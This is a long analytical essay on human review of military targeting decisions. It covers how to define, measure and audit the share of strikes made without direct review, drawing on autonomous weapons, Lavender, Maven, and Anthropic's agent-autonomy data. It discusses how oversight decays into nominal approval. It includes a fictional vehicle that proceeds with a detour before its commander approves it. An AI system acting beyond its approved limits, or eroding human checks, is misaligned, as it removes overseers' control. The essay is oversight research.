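The speed argument holds for missile defense. If thirty missiles approach a ship at once, a crew that has to study each one will probably lose the ship. Missiles also carry no people, so the main risk of firing without review is to aircraft that the system mistakes for missiles.

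The argument that human review is too slow also applies to some cyber defense. The essay in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes two days to approve each fix will often be too late. But staff can usually undo a bad fix, unlike a missile strike. The essay limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and recommends separating reversible actions from irreversible ones.

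For planned strikes, an hour of review adds about 1.4 percent to the 72-hour planning cycle. It may add nothing if reviewers work while crews prepare the aircraft. Review also doesn't have to reduce the number of strikes, because reviewers can work in parallel. A hundred reviewers spending an hour on each target can review 1,000 targets in ten hours. Employing that many reviewers is expensive, but the expense isn't evidence that review loses wars.

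Acting first can be disastrous when the decision is whether to escalate. A government that retaliates within seconds for an attack that never happened has started a war. If both sides let software respond, each response gives the other side evidence of hostility, and people may not have time to discover that the first report was wrong. Even after a nuclear warning, the short deadline for responding is partly the government's own choice.

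Sparrow expected human approval to solve the problem of responsibility only for a while, because he thought the pressures that lead armies to build autonomous weapons would also lead them to let those weapons choose targets. He may be right, but predicting that armies will do this does not justify it.

### Design

1. How often a system attacks the wrong target depends mainly on how people build, test and limit it.
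2. A reviewer at the last moment has no better information than the system and less ability to process it.
3. So review at the last moment adds little.

Santoro illustrates the argument with soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. They may attack a harmless van or let a bomb through, and any rule that reduces one error increases the other. He argues that commanders and lawyers should decide how to balance these errors beforehand, because soldiers under fire will do so inconsistently. He would keep people watching for signs that the whole system is failing, but would not rely on them to overrule individual decisions.

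To test premise 2, suppose that 200 of 10,000 white vans carry bombs. A system flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags 180 vans with bombs and 490 without. Nearly three quarters of the flagged vans are harmless, and a reviewer who has only the system's data can do little to tell which ones.

The reviewer could instead have a source of her own, such as a second camera, that is as accurate as the system and makes unrelated errors. If she used it to check all 670 flagged vans, she would clear about 465 of the harmless ones and wrongly clear 18 that carry bombs. Of the remaining vans, 87 percent would carry bombs, up from 27 percent of those flagged. A late check can therefore help a lot, but only if the reviewer has evidence the system lacks.

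Engineers could connect the second camera to the system instead, and often they should. But they have to think of it beforehand, and they can't foresee every case. The enemy may surrender or a ceasefire may begin while the drones are in the air. No test of the missile would have revealed that the building in Minab had become a school.

Santoro sees no reason to expect a stressed operator to do better than a well-trained model in a situation too new for the model to handle. Often she wouldn't, but she can notice that a situation is strange and hold fire without understanding it. Engineers can build a system that does the same, provided it can recognize situations it can't handle. Holding fire also doesn't help if the strange object is an incoming missile.

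### Control through limits set in advance

Wood gives the fullest defense of weapons that act without anyone's approval at the time. He thinks it is reasonable to demand meaningful human control, but that requiring it for each attack is a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons. That requirement would also rule out many anti-missile systems and the active protection systems that defend vehicles, which few people object to. It might also rule out older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

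In Wood's view, people control a weapon through the limits they set before using it. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations, but can't tell them from bulldozers. Its user could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are asleep. The user could also limit its range and running time, require several sensors to agree, and load a list of markings it must not attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop.

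Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They require that a system respond to the moral reasons relevant to the situation, and that its actions be traceable to someone with a proper moral understanding of them. They doubt that autonomous weapons can meet the first requirement. Wood replies that people control a thermostat even though it knows nothing of their reasons for wanting a warm room, and that international law doesn't require weapons to reason.

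The reply works, but it also shows how little Wood's kind of control guarantees. He writes that a person who fires blindly into the air still controls her weapon and is merely using it with gross negligence. By that standard, an officer could have meaningful control of a drone that kills a farmer working at night. The standard helps to establish who is responsible, but not whether the attack was a mistake or whether someone looking at the video could have stopped it. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't learn in the field.

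Wood worries less about autonomous weapons than about decision-support systems, even though a person approves every strike when using the latter. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think about bystanders and limits beforehand because she can't intervene later, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can defer to it. He calls autonomous weapons "will-extending" and says that decision-support systems often become "will-offloading". This fits reports that officers using Lavender spent seconds on each name. But an officer launching an autonomous weapon can also copy yesterday's search area without thinking, and a good decision-support program can draw an officer's attention to something she missed. How carefully an officer thinks probably depends more on her workload and training than on which kind of system she uses.

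### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), a mostly Australian group, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* for dropping the word "control". They say that the word suggests micromanagement, and that control requires a radio link that an enemy can jam and wastes the speed of autonomous systems. They prefer a model based on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and her subordinates decide how to carry it out. Devitt (2023) had already used the phrase, in a paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, for a somewhat different idea. She proposed "advance control directives", modeled on the instructions that patients write for their future medical care, which would specify what a machine may do in given circumstances.

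Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to consult her about any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle requests permission, detects that the message has not gone through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it.

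That initiative is sensible for an ambulance, but for an armed drone limited to a search area, it would mean attacking people in a place that nobody had approved, and the commander's later consent would come too late to help them. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the mutual trust on which mission command depends doesn't apply to machines. A human lieutenant also knows that she may face a court-martial if she exceeds her orders. Both versions of meaningful human command are forms of advance approval, and they are most convincing where a mistake would do little harm or the machine cannot exceed its limits.

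### Rules that promise a check nobody can perform

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks a weak rule on human oversight can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. Second, relying on this check legitimizes faulty systems, creates a false sense of security, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the operator.

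The essay in The Cipher Brief gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems. To comply with Pentagon restrictions, it employed Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often didn't understand the changes and so couldn't check them. The essay argues that when review becomes a formality like this, it slows an army down without adding any safety.

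Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The claim that people can't review decisions effectively comes from a study of civilian policies. It is too strong for some military tasks, since reviewers in experiments ranged from nearly useless to fairly good, but it seems fair for a 20-second check. Public review would also be difficult for secret weapons, though a legislative committee with security clearances could do much of it.

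The main uncertainty is what an army would do without the rule. If commanders would reject a poor targeting program unless they could promise that humans make the final decision, then the promise does harm, as Green fears. If they would use the program anyway, abolishing the rule would remove even the 20 seconds of review. His proposal makes sense in both cases because it requires the government to show that review works before relying on it.

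### Which arguments apply to strategic decisions

The case for direct review is much stronger for strategic decisions than for most others, at least when people know in advance that a decision is strategic. Voters and legislators need to know who chose to start a war and why. A leader who authorized a program to retaliate could answer for that authorization, but could not explain why a particular attack justified a war. Whether a war is worth fighting is also a question of values, and the public has a claim to be heard on it.

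The need for speed is a weaker objection to reviewing strategic decisions because leaders usually have hours or longer to make them, and errors are so hard to reverse. There are few such decisions, so reviewing all of them thoroughly adds little work. Spending an extra day on the evidence for war may lose some surprise, but it could prevent a mistaken war that can last for years.

The design argument is also much weaker for the decision to start a war. Engineers can test a missile defense system against thousands of simulated and real targets, but they can't do the same for this decision, because there have been few comparable cases and each had its own politics. Software can still help, for instance by searching the intelligence for contradictions, as long as the leader and her advisers can examine the evidence themselves. Review wouldn't guarantee good decisions, and it didn't stop President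 Bush from bombing the farm outside Baghdad.

None of this helps with decisions like Captain Rogers's, which are recognized as strategic only afterward. Extending the rule to every shot in self-defense would endanger crews under real attack. Design and limits set in advance offer more protection. Before sending a cruiser to fight near Bandar Abbas, planners could have spent days working out how its crew should tell airliners from fighters leaving the same runway.

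## How the share of unreviewed decisions is defined

A government that does not require direct review of every decision can still report how often it happens. The obvious measure is the unreviewed share:

unreviewed share = decisions without direct human review ÷ all decisions counted

The share of unreviewed decisions depends on what counts as review, what counts as one decision, which decisions are included, and whether some are weighted more than others. Each of these choices can change the share greatly, even if the military actions are the same.

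### One thousand strikes, four answers

In this invented example, an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, about as many as the United States carried out on the first day of the war with Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Analysts with the power to stop a strike examine the evidence for 600 of the strikes. Officers approve another 250 one at a time without opening the evidence files. Loitering munitions choose the targets for 120 strikes inside an area that a commander has approved, and air defenses in automatic mode carry out the other 30, all against incoming missiles and drones.

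| What is enough to count as review | Strikes without it | Unreviewed share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines the evidence for the strike | 400 | 40% |
| Someone approves the individual strike | 150 | 15% |
| Someone approves the strike or the area | 30 | 3% |
| Someone approves the strike or the area, or switches on automatic mode | 0 | 0% |

All four percentages are correct, so an official can use the last row to say that humans were involved in every strike, while a critic uses the first to say that nobody looked at 400 of the targets. Direct review requires someone to examine the evidence, so 40 percent is the strict answer. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control over AI, argues that oversight breaks down when people stay in the process but lack the time or data to scrutinize anything. That is a good reason to prefer the 40 percent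 figure, because the 15 percent figure would leave out those cases.

The other rows are still useful because they separate problems with different remedies. The air force could deal with the 250 nominal approvals by hiring more analysts or choosing fewer targets. It would have to use different weapons or tactics to review the 120 strikes by loitering munitions. It might reasonably leave the 30 intercepts as they are.

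### What counts as one decision

The example treats each strike as one decision, but the unit could be much larger or smaller. If the unit is a campaign, a president who studied the case for war made one reviewed decision, and the unreviewed share is zero even if nobody reviewed any of the next 1,000 strikes. If the unit is a shot, a C-RAM gun that fires hundreds of rounds at one rocket could add more decisions to the count than a month of planned bombing. If the unit is a classification, a program that labels every vehicle in a video makes thousands of decisions before an officer considers a single target.

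The choice of unit can change the measured share, as a civilian study shows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 "tool calls", which are single actions by an AI agent such as running code or sending a message. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which leaves 27 percent without one. But each call counts separately, so an agent that edits files 500 times has 500 times the weight of an agent that sends one email. Counting agents or completed tasks might give quite a different figure. The 27 percent is a minimum, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

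The law of war uses the attack as its unit, but the term is too loosely defined for statistics. In remarks at the UN talks in Geneva, Article 36 (2015) said that an attack can include several uses of force but "must be bounded in time and space". The group did not give a figure for either limit. In a background paper for the same talks, Article 36 (2016) warned that autonomous weapons could lead armies to treat a large operation as a single attack. Lawyers who assessed only the operation as a whole might then approve it even though it contained individual strikes that broke the law.

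The same stretching can lower the unreviewed share. Suppose officers signed the 250 nominal approvals as ten lists of 25, the loitering munitions searched six areas, and the air defenses ran in automatic mode for one night. If each list, area and night counts as one decision, 17 of 617 decisions are unreviewed, or 2.8 percent. Splitting the reviewed decisions also lowers the share. If staff record the target, the weapon and the timing as three decisions for each of the 600 reviewed strikes, it falls from 40 to 18 percent.

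The best protection is probably to count each target once, regardless of how many signatures or bombs it took. This fits the definition of direct review, which concerns a target the reviewer could point to. Counting this way would not settle whether the strikes were legal. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, argues that attackers can sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, but may need to be much more directly involved in other cases.

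### Decisions not to strike

The 1,000 strikes leave out every target that someone or something rejected. In the full sentence that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Cooper promised that humans will also decide "what not to shoot". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss targets as well as decisions to choose them. If a cell of 20 people, the number XVIII Airborne Corps used with Maven, made all of these decisions, each one would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

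Suppose that software in the invented campaign also discarded 50,000 objects without showing them to anyone. Counting each discard as an unreviewed decision gives 50,400 unreviewed decisions out of 51,000, so the strict share rises from 40 to 98.8 percent.

How sensible that figure is depends on what the objects were. Most may have been trees and delivery vans that no officer would have considered attacking, and it would be odd to count discarding each one as a military decision. But if the software discarded a missile launcher that later hit a city, most people would want to know that nobody had seen it. One compromise is to count only the discarded objects that the software had first rated as possible targets. If there were 500, the share would be 900 out of 1,500, or 60 percent. The share then depends heavily on the software's threshold for a possible target, which engineers can change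 without telling anyone outside. It is safer to report the discards separately, along with the threshold.

People also decide not to strike, and leaving these decisions out makes the unreviewed share too high. If analysts examined and rejected 200 targets in addition to the 1,000 that the air force attacked, 800 of the 1,200 decisions had direct review, and the unreviewed share is 33 percent.

### Decisions that software shapes earlier

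An analyst may spend an hour studying video of one building and have full authority to refuse the strike, but software may have picked that building from 3,000 others. Her review covers the strike but not the choice of building. A count limited to autonomous weapons would leave out the software's role in that choice. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, points out that these weapons act only when a mission is carried out, whereas decision-support systems contribute at several earlier stages.

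Rule-makers have sometimes included these earlier steps. DiNapoli quotes a rule in the 2024 US framework on AI in national security, since rescinded, that covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The SCHUFA ruling also covered an earlier step, the credit score, although a bank employee had made the final decision, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*.

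Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. If military decisions were counted on the same basis, the count would be unstable, because a program could move in and out of it as officers' habits changed.

It would be clearer to classify each strike by what the reviewer did and to report the software's role separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI companies, with a survey that would ask staff whether AI generated the options that people chose from, supplied the analysis, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. An air force could include the same questions in every strike file. If software had proposed 450 of the 600 directly reviewed targets, the unreviewed share would still be 40 percent, but the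 air force would report those 450 separately.

### Weighting by consequence

A plain count gives a drone shot down over the sea the same weight as a bomb on an apartment block. Suppose the 250 nominally approved strikes hit buildings in towns, and the air force weights each of them four times as heavily as any other strike. Without the discarded objects, the calculation is:

(250 × 4 + 120 + 30) ÷ (600 + 250 × 4 + 120 + 30) = 1,150 ÷ 1,750 = 65.7%

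The weight of four is arbitrary, and a different choice could have the opposite effect. A careful air force would send its most dangerous strikes to the analysts. If the 600 reviewed strikes were the ones in towns and each carried a weight of four, the unreviewed share would be 14 percent.

Weighting strikes by expected deaths may be less arbitrary, because planners already estimate civilian harm before many strikes, but the estimates are likely to be least accurate where nobody examined the evidence. If a database labels a school as part of a naval base, as reportedly happened in Minab, the estimate includes no children and the strike gets a low weight. Weighting by actual deaths avoids this problem, though investigators may dispute the toll for years, and one strike with many deaths could dominate the result.

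Giving every decision equal weight, whatever its consequences, is also a judgment. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a share calculated over all actions reveals little about those few. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest uses. An air force could avoid choosing weights by publishing separate shares for strikes in towns, strikes elsewhere and air defense.

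### Comparing two figures

Two countries that fought in the same way may report shares of 3 percent and 40 percent if they define the share differently. Social media companies have already run into this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database and to publish summary reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that Facebook and Instagram had labeled no decisions in the database as fully automated, even though their own reports gave figures for automatic removals. The two sets of figures matched only if fully and partly automated decisions were counted together.

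The European Commission introduced common templates for the summary reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports to use them with 630 million database entries from the eight largest platforms, and found that some platforms' reports still conflicted with their database entries. Armed forces would probably be less consistent, since they have no common template and much stronger reasons for secrecy.

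Comparing one country with itself over time is easier but can still mislead. Suppose the invented air force fights the same way the next month, but the enemy launches many more missiles and the air defenses make 330 intercepts instead of 30. The unreviewed share rises from 40 to 54 percent. A newspaper might report that commanders were handing more decisions to machines, although analysts treated planned strikes as before. Without the intercepts, the share is 38 percent in both months.

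Even a real shift toward advance approval doesn't always mean that people are paying less attention. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approvals with supervision. Supervision works well for code because programmers can usually undo a mistake, but a supervisor has to interrupt a drone before it hits the wrong house, since the strike can't be undone.

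### When only strategic decisions count

Counting only strategic decisions excludes most of the missiles, vans and routine strikes, but it leaves very few cases under any of the three tests of "strategic". If a country makes five such decisions in a year and its leaders directly review four, the unreviewed share is 20 percent. If they review only three, it doubles to 40 percent. If we treated the five decisions as a random sample, one unreviewed case would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

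Someone also has to decide which decisions to count. Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI companies, which would have to define their high-stakes decisions before they could track them. Counting only the decisions that turned out to have large consequences will tend to overstate the unreviewed share, because it includes hurried decisions that went wrong and leaves out similar ones that went right. The *Vincennes* case would be counted because the ship's captain shot down an airliner. If he had checked the evidence no more carefully but hit an Iranian fighter, the case would probably have been left out as a tactical event.

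The percentage would also miss most decisions not to act. For instance, a count of nuclear launches would leave out the officers' dismissal of the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, which may have been the most important human review of the period. With so few cases, a short published account of each would be more informative than a percentage.

### What a published figure should state

A government could avoid most of these problems by publishing counts instead of one share. For the invented campaign, an adequate statement might read as follows:

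> In March we attacked 1,000 targets, counting each target once. Someone with authority to refuse examined the evidence for 600 before the attack. Officers individually approved another 250 without examining the evidence. Munitions selected another 120 inside approved areas, and air defenses in automatic mode engaged the other 30. Software proposed 700 of the 1,000 targets and discarded 50,000 objects that nobody saw, including 500 it had rated as possible targets.

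Readers could calculate any of the unweighted strike shares from this, including the one the government would prefer not to report. The statement should also explain what "examined" means in practice. Chan and colleagues warn that companies cannot compare their results if one counts a quick glance as review and another requires a detailed audit. Strikes with missing records need their own category, because staff may otherwise assume that someone reviewed them. If the government uses weights, it should publish them next to the unweighted figures. If it changes a definition, it should recalculate the earlier figures or start a new series.

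Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including no approval. A military version would show what the rules allow, alongside the counts of what people did. Governments would have good reason to keep some entries secret, such as the conditions under which a ship's defenses fire automatically, but they could show those entries to legislators with security clearances.

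### False precision

The main objection to publishing such numbers is that they look far more exact than they are. A share of 98.8 percent depends on what a program labeled as an object, yet it appears to be accurate to within a tenth of a point. Even simple counts can be badly wrong. The EU requires platforms to report their monthly users in each country, and Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had reported 47 million for the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Adding every Dutch business and the average number of foreign tourists in a month brings the total to only about 28.5 million. Google complained that the guidance was imprecise. Establishing whether an officer really examined a video is much harder than counting YouTube viewers.

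Measuring work can also distort it. During the Vietnam War, American advisers graded the security of thousands of hamlets, and officials used the grades to report what percentage of the population was secure. The percentages looked scientific, but the grades were subjective and sometimes manipulated. A commander under orders to reduce the unreviewed share could have officers open every file for ten seconds and record the strikes as reviewed. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models may displace the judgment that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. A published target of 10 percent unreviewed might likewise make that share seem acceptable.

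These are good reasons not to publish a single percentage with a decimal point, or to reward commanders for lowering it, but they are weaker reasons for publishing nothing. If auditors doubt whether 100 of the 600 direct reviews were genuine, the strict share is somewhere between 40 and 50 percent. That range is imprecise, but it still rules out the claim that someone examined every target. Officials already promise that humans make every final decision, which amounts to claiming that the unreviewed share is zero without defining review or giving a margin of error.

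## How the share could be measured and verified

No armed force appears to publish its unreviewed share under any definition, and no outside researcher appears to have estimated one. Ukraine publishes the most related data. Its officials regularly release figures on drone strikes and drone guidance software, but these count weapons, purchases or steps in an attack, not decisions that a person reviewed.

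### What the published figures count

Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander in chief, said drones carried out about 60 percent of strikes on front-line targets in November 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025). Officials cited by The Cipher Brief credited drones with more than 80 percent of targets destroyed by the end of that year. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, put the share of strikes at 95 percent, as Thomas reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). The 60 and 80 percent figures are only a few weeks apart and probably differ because they were counted differently.

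All three figures describe the type of weapon. A pilot who recognizes a tank on her screen and steers a drone into it has directly reviewed that strike, so drones could carry out 95 percent of strikes while the unreviewed share stayed near zero.

Figures on AI guidance are more relevant. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) describes research by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She could confirm AI guidance on only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, or about 0.5 percent, but cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

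Drones with autonomous navigation can account for a much larger share of hits than of purchases. Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If we take the middle of each range and assume that crews use both kinds of drone in the same way, drones with autonomous navigation would account for 2.5 percent of hits when they make up 0.5 percent of the drones, and 83 percent when they make up half.

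"AI guidance" also covers very different amounts of human involvement. On small attack drones, it usually means the pilot selects an object on her screen and the drone keeps flying toward it if jamming cuts the link, according to the Kyiv Independent. A pilot who looks carefully before selecting has directly reviewed the strike. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes longer-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and use live video to identify military equipment. If nobody picked out the particular vehicle beforehand, the strike counts as advance approval. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, as Hunder reported in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), but it has published no count of how often a human does.

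The closest available figure for the share of machine-targeted strikes covers only one weapon, the American-made Hornet loitering munition. A defense source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). "Most" could mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. It is also unclear what the software decided, since an officer might have chosen a fuel depot from satellite images and left only the last part of the flight to the drone.

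Some figures are easy to misread. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that an interceptor drone automated 95 percent of the process of shooting down a Russian drone, from launch to destruction. That figure refers to the steps in one interception, not the share of interceptions that were automated. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. Without a starting figure, that could be a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of strikes or from 5 to 50 percent. In *Smart weapons*, the ministry also says it wants computer vision and AI on every front-line drone, but a drone can have the software without the pilot using it.

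### What a software company can measure

The unreviewed share is much easier to measure when one company runs the software, as Anthropic's 2026 study of AI agents shows. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needs the user's approval for each action unless the user changes the settings, so the company can count how often people turn approval off. It found that they did so in about 20 percent of sessions among new users and over 40 percent among the most experienced, who had used the agent for roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

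Anthropic cautions that part of this increase may come from users adjusting the default to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. Defaults can also affect the measured share of military decisions that go unreviewed. If one headquarters installs targeting software that waits for approval and another installs the same software with automatic approval, their shares may differ even if their officers are equally careful.

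The 20 and 40 percent figures show how often the agent did not have to wait for a person, so they are also unsuitable for measuring direct review. In the other sessions the agent waited, but the user may have approved every action without reading it, which would be nominal approval.

Anthropic also measured how long the agent works between messages from the user. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, the median stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The median alone would not have shown that growth. Armed forces could similarly publish how long their weapons operate without contact, including the longest cases.

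### Logs and the time spent on each approval

Targeting software can record which files each person opened, how long they stayed open, and what the person did next. Such logs are most useful for showing that review did not happen. If nobody with authority to refuse a strike opened the evidence for it, the strike had nominal approval at most. If an air force carries out 1,000 strikes and its logs show that someone opened the evidence for 700, the unreviewed share is at least 30 percent. It may well be higher, because an officer can open a video without watching it.

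Even that minimum can be wrong, because staff sometimes watch one large screen together or look at printed photographs, and the log doesn't record those viewings. Auditors should investigate a few dozen of the supposedly unopened files before relying on the figure.

Ukraine has shown that an army at war can record tens of thousands of strikes in a month. Its ePoints program awards units points for confirmed hits, and units can exchange the points for equipment. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026), units record each result on video in DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and a fund under a different ministry verifies it. In August 2026 the program counted more than 35,000 hits on fixed-wing drones and nearly 24,000 on multirotor drones, and confirmed 30,246 Russian soldiers killed or wounded.

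The verifiers check what the unit hit, but not what the pilot examined before attacking. When a pilot flies a drone by video, though, the recording shows much of what she saw. An auditor could watch it and judge whether the target was recognizable before she committed to the attack.

A database of hits also leaves out the attacks that people called off. Syrskyi's figures for November 2025 include more than 304,000 drone missions and 81,500 targets destroyed or damaged. Many of the other missions were presumably misses or reconnaissance flights, but in some a pilot must have looked at a possible target and decided not to attack it.

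The time spent on each approval is easy to calculate from logs, but averages are misleading. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 57 minutes on each of the other ten, the average is six minutes. Counting the approvals that were too fast for review is more useful. For example, an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds cannot have watched a two-minute video at normal speed.

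A long review time proves little, because a file may stay open while the officer is away. No single minimum time suits every target, either. An analyst who has watched the same airfield for years may need only half a minute to see that nothing has changed, while a newcomer might need an hour to understand the same picture.

### Override rates and interviews

Override rates are hard to interpret when nobody knows how often the software is wrong, but comparing reviewers can make them more informative. Suppose the software randomly assigns 500 recommendations to each of two officers. One rejects 30 and the other rejects one. Both probably received a similar mix of good and bad targets, so the difference almost certainly comes from the officers. An auditor can't tell from the difference which officer is right, but can use it to decide whose files to read first.

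The same comparison works for one officer over time. If she rejects 6 percent of recommendations on quiet nights and 1 percent on busy ones, and the targets are alike, she is probably checking less when she is busy.

Interviews can reveal what logs don't record, such as whether an officer thought she was allowed to refuse. The six officers who talked to a journalist about Lavender could describe the practice, but they couldn't say what percentage of decisions went unreviewed. Interviewing a random sample of reviewers could produce an estimate if they answered honestly, but they may not, because admitting to signing unread files could damage their careers.

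Survey researchers have a way to protect people who answer such questions, which the economist Stanley Warner first proposed in 1965. In one version, each officer secretly tosses a coin. After heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is. After tails, she answers honestly whether she approved any strike last month without opening the evidence. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but about half of the officers will say "yes" because of the coin, so the true share can be calculated:

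share of officers who did it = 2 × (share answering "yes" − 50%)

If 65 percent of 200 officers answer "yes", the estimate is 30 percent. The protection makes the result much less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 17 to 43 percent. The survey also counts officers rather than decisions, so an officer who did this once counts as much as one who did it a hundred times.

### Random audits

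The most direct method is to pick decisions at random and reconstruct what happened, using logs, messages and interviews while people still remember. If the true unreviewed share is *p*, the chance of finding no unreviewed decision among 300 picked at random is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is 0.99 percent, so auditors who find none can put the 95 percent upper bound on the unreviewed share at about 1 percent.

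The size of the campaign hardly affects this result. For the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in Iran, 300 randomly chosen files would have been enough for a bound of 1 percent, which would still allow up to 130 unreviewed strikes.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose auditors take ten files from each of 30 officers, and an officer who skips one review tends to skip others. If the correlation between files from the same officer is 0.3, the 300 files provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to nearly 4 percent. Spreading the sample over more officers and days would help.

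A random sample may also contain hardly any of the most important decisions. Auditors could examine every strike that staff had classed as sensitive and sample only the rest, but a case like that of the *Vincennes* would still be in the sampled group.

Auditors make mistakes too. They may accept an unreviewed decision because the officer left the video open, or flag a proper review because the officer worked from a printed image. We can correct for this if we know how often each mistake occurs:

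true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-flag rate)

The recognition rate is the share of unreviewed decisions that auditors flag as unreviewed. The false-flag rate is the share of properly reviewed decisions that they wrongly flag. If the recognition rate is 60 percent, the false-flag rate is 2 percent, and auditors flag 10 percent of all files, then the true share of unreviewed decisions is (10 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or about 13.8 percent.

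For example, suppose 138 of 1,000 decisions were unreviewed. The auditors correctly flag 83 of those and wrongly flag 17 of the other 862, for a total of 100 flags. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The result depends heavily on how good the auditors are.

| Unreviewed decisions recognized | Proper reviews wrongly flagged | True share if auditors flag 10% |
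|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10.3% |
| 60% | 2% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 2% | 21.1% |
| 60% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, every flagged file could have been flagged by mistake. Sampling adds more uncertainty. If the auditors flagged 30 files out of 300, the 95 percent interval around 13.8 percent runs from about 8 to 20 percent, even if the two error rates are known exactly.

Those error rates have to come from cases where the answer is known. For instance, observers could sit with reviewers during an exercise, note what they examined, and later give the files to auditors who weren't there. If auditors recognize only 60 percent of unreviewed decisions and never flag a proper review, finding none in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

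### Planted errors

Researchers can also plant recommendations that they know to be wrong, such as a clinic labeled as a command post, and count how many the reviewers catch. To turn that into a share, they first give the same errors to attentive reviewers, who have plenty of time and instructions to check everything. Suppose the attentive reviewers catch 90 percent and reviewers working normally catch 54 percent. If decisions that get no real review catch no errors:

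share that got real review = 54% ÷ 90% = 60%

The unreviewed share would then be 40 percent. With 100 planted errors, its 95 percent interval would run from about 29 to 51 percent.

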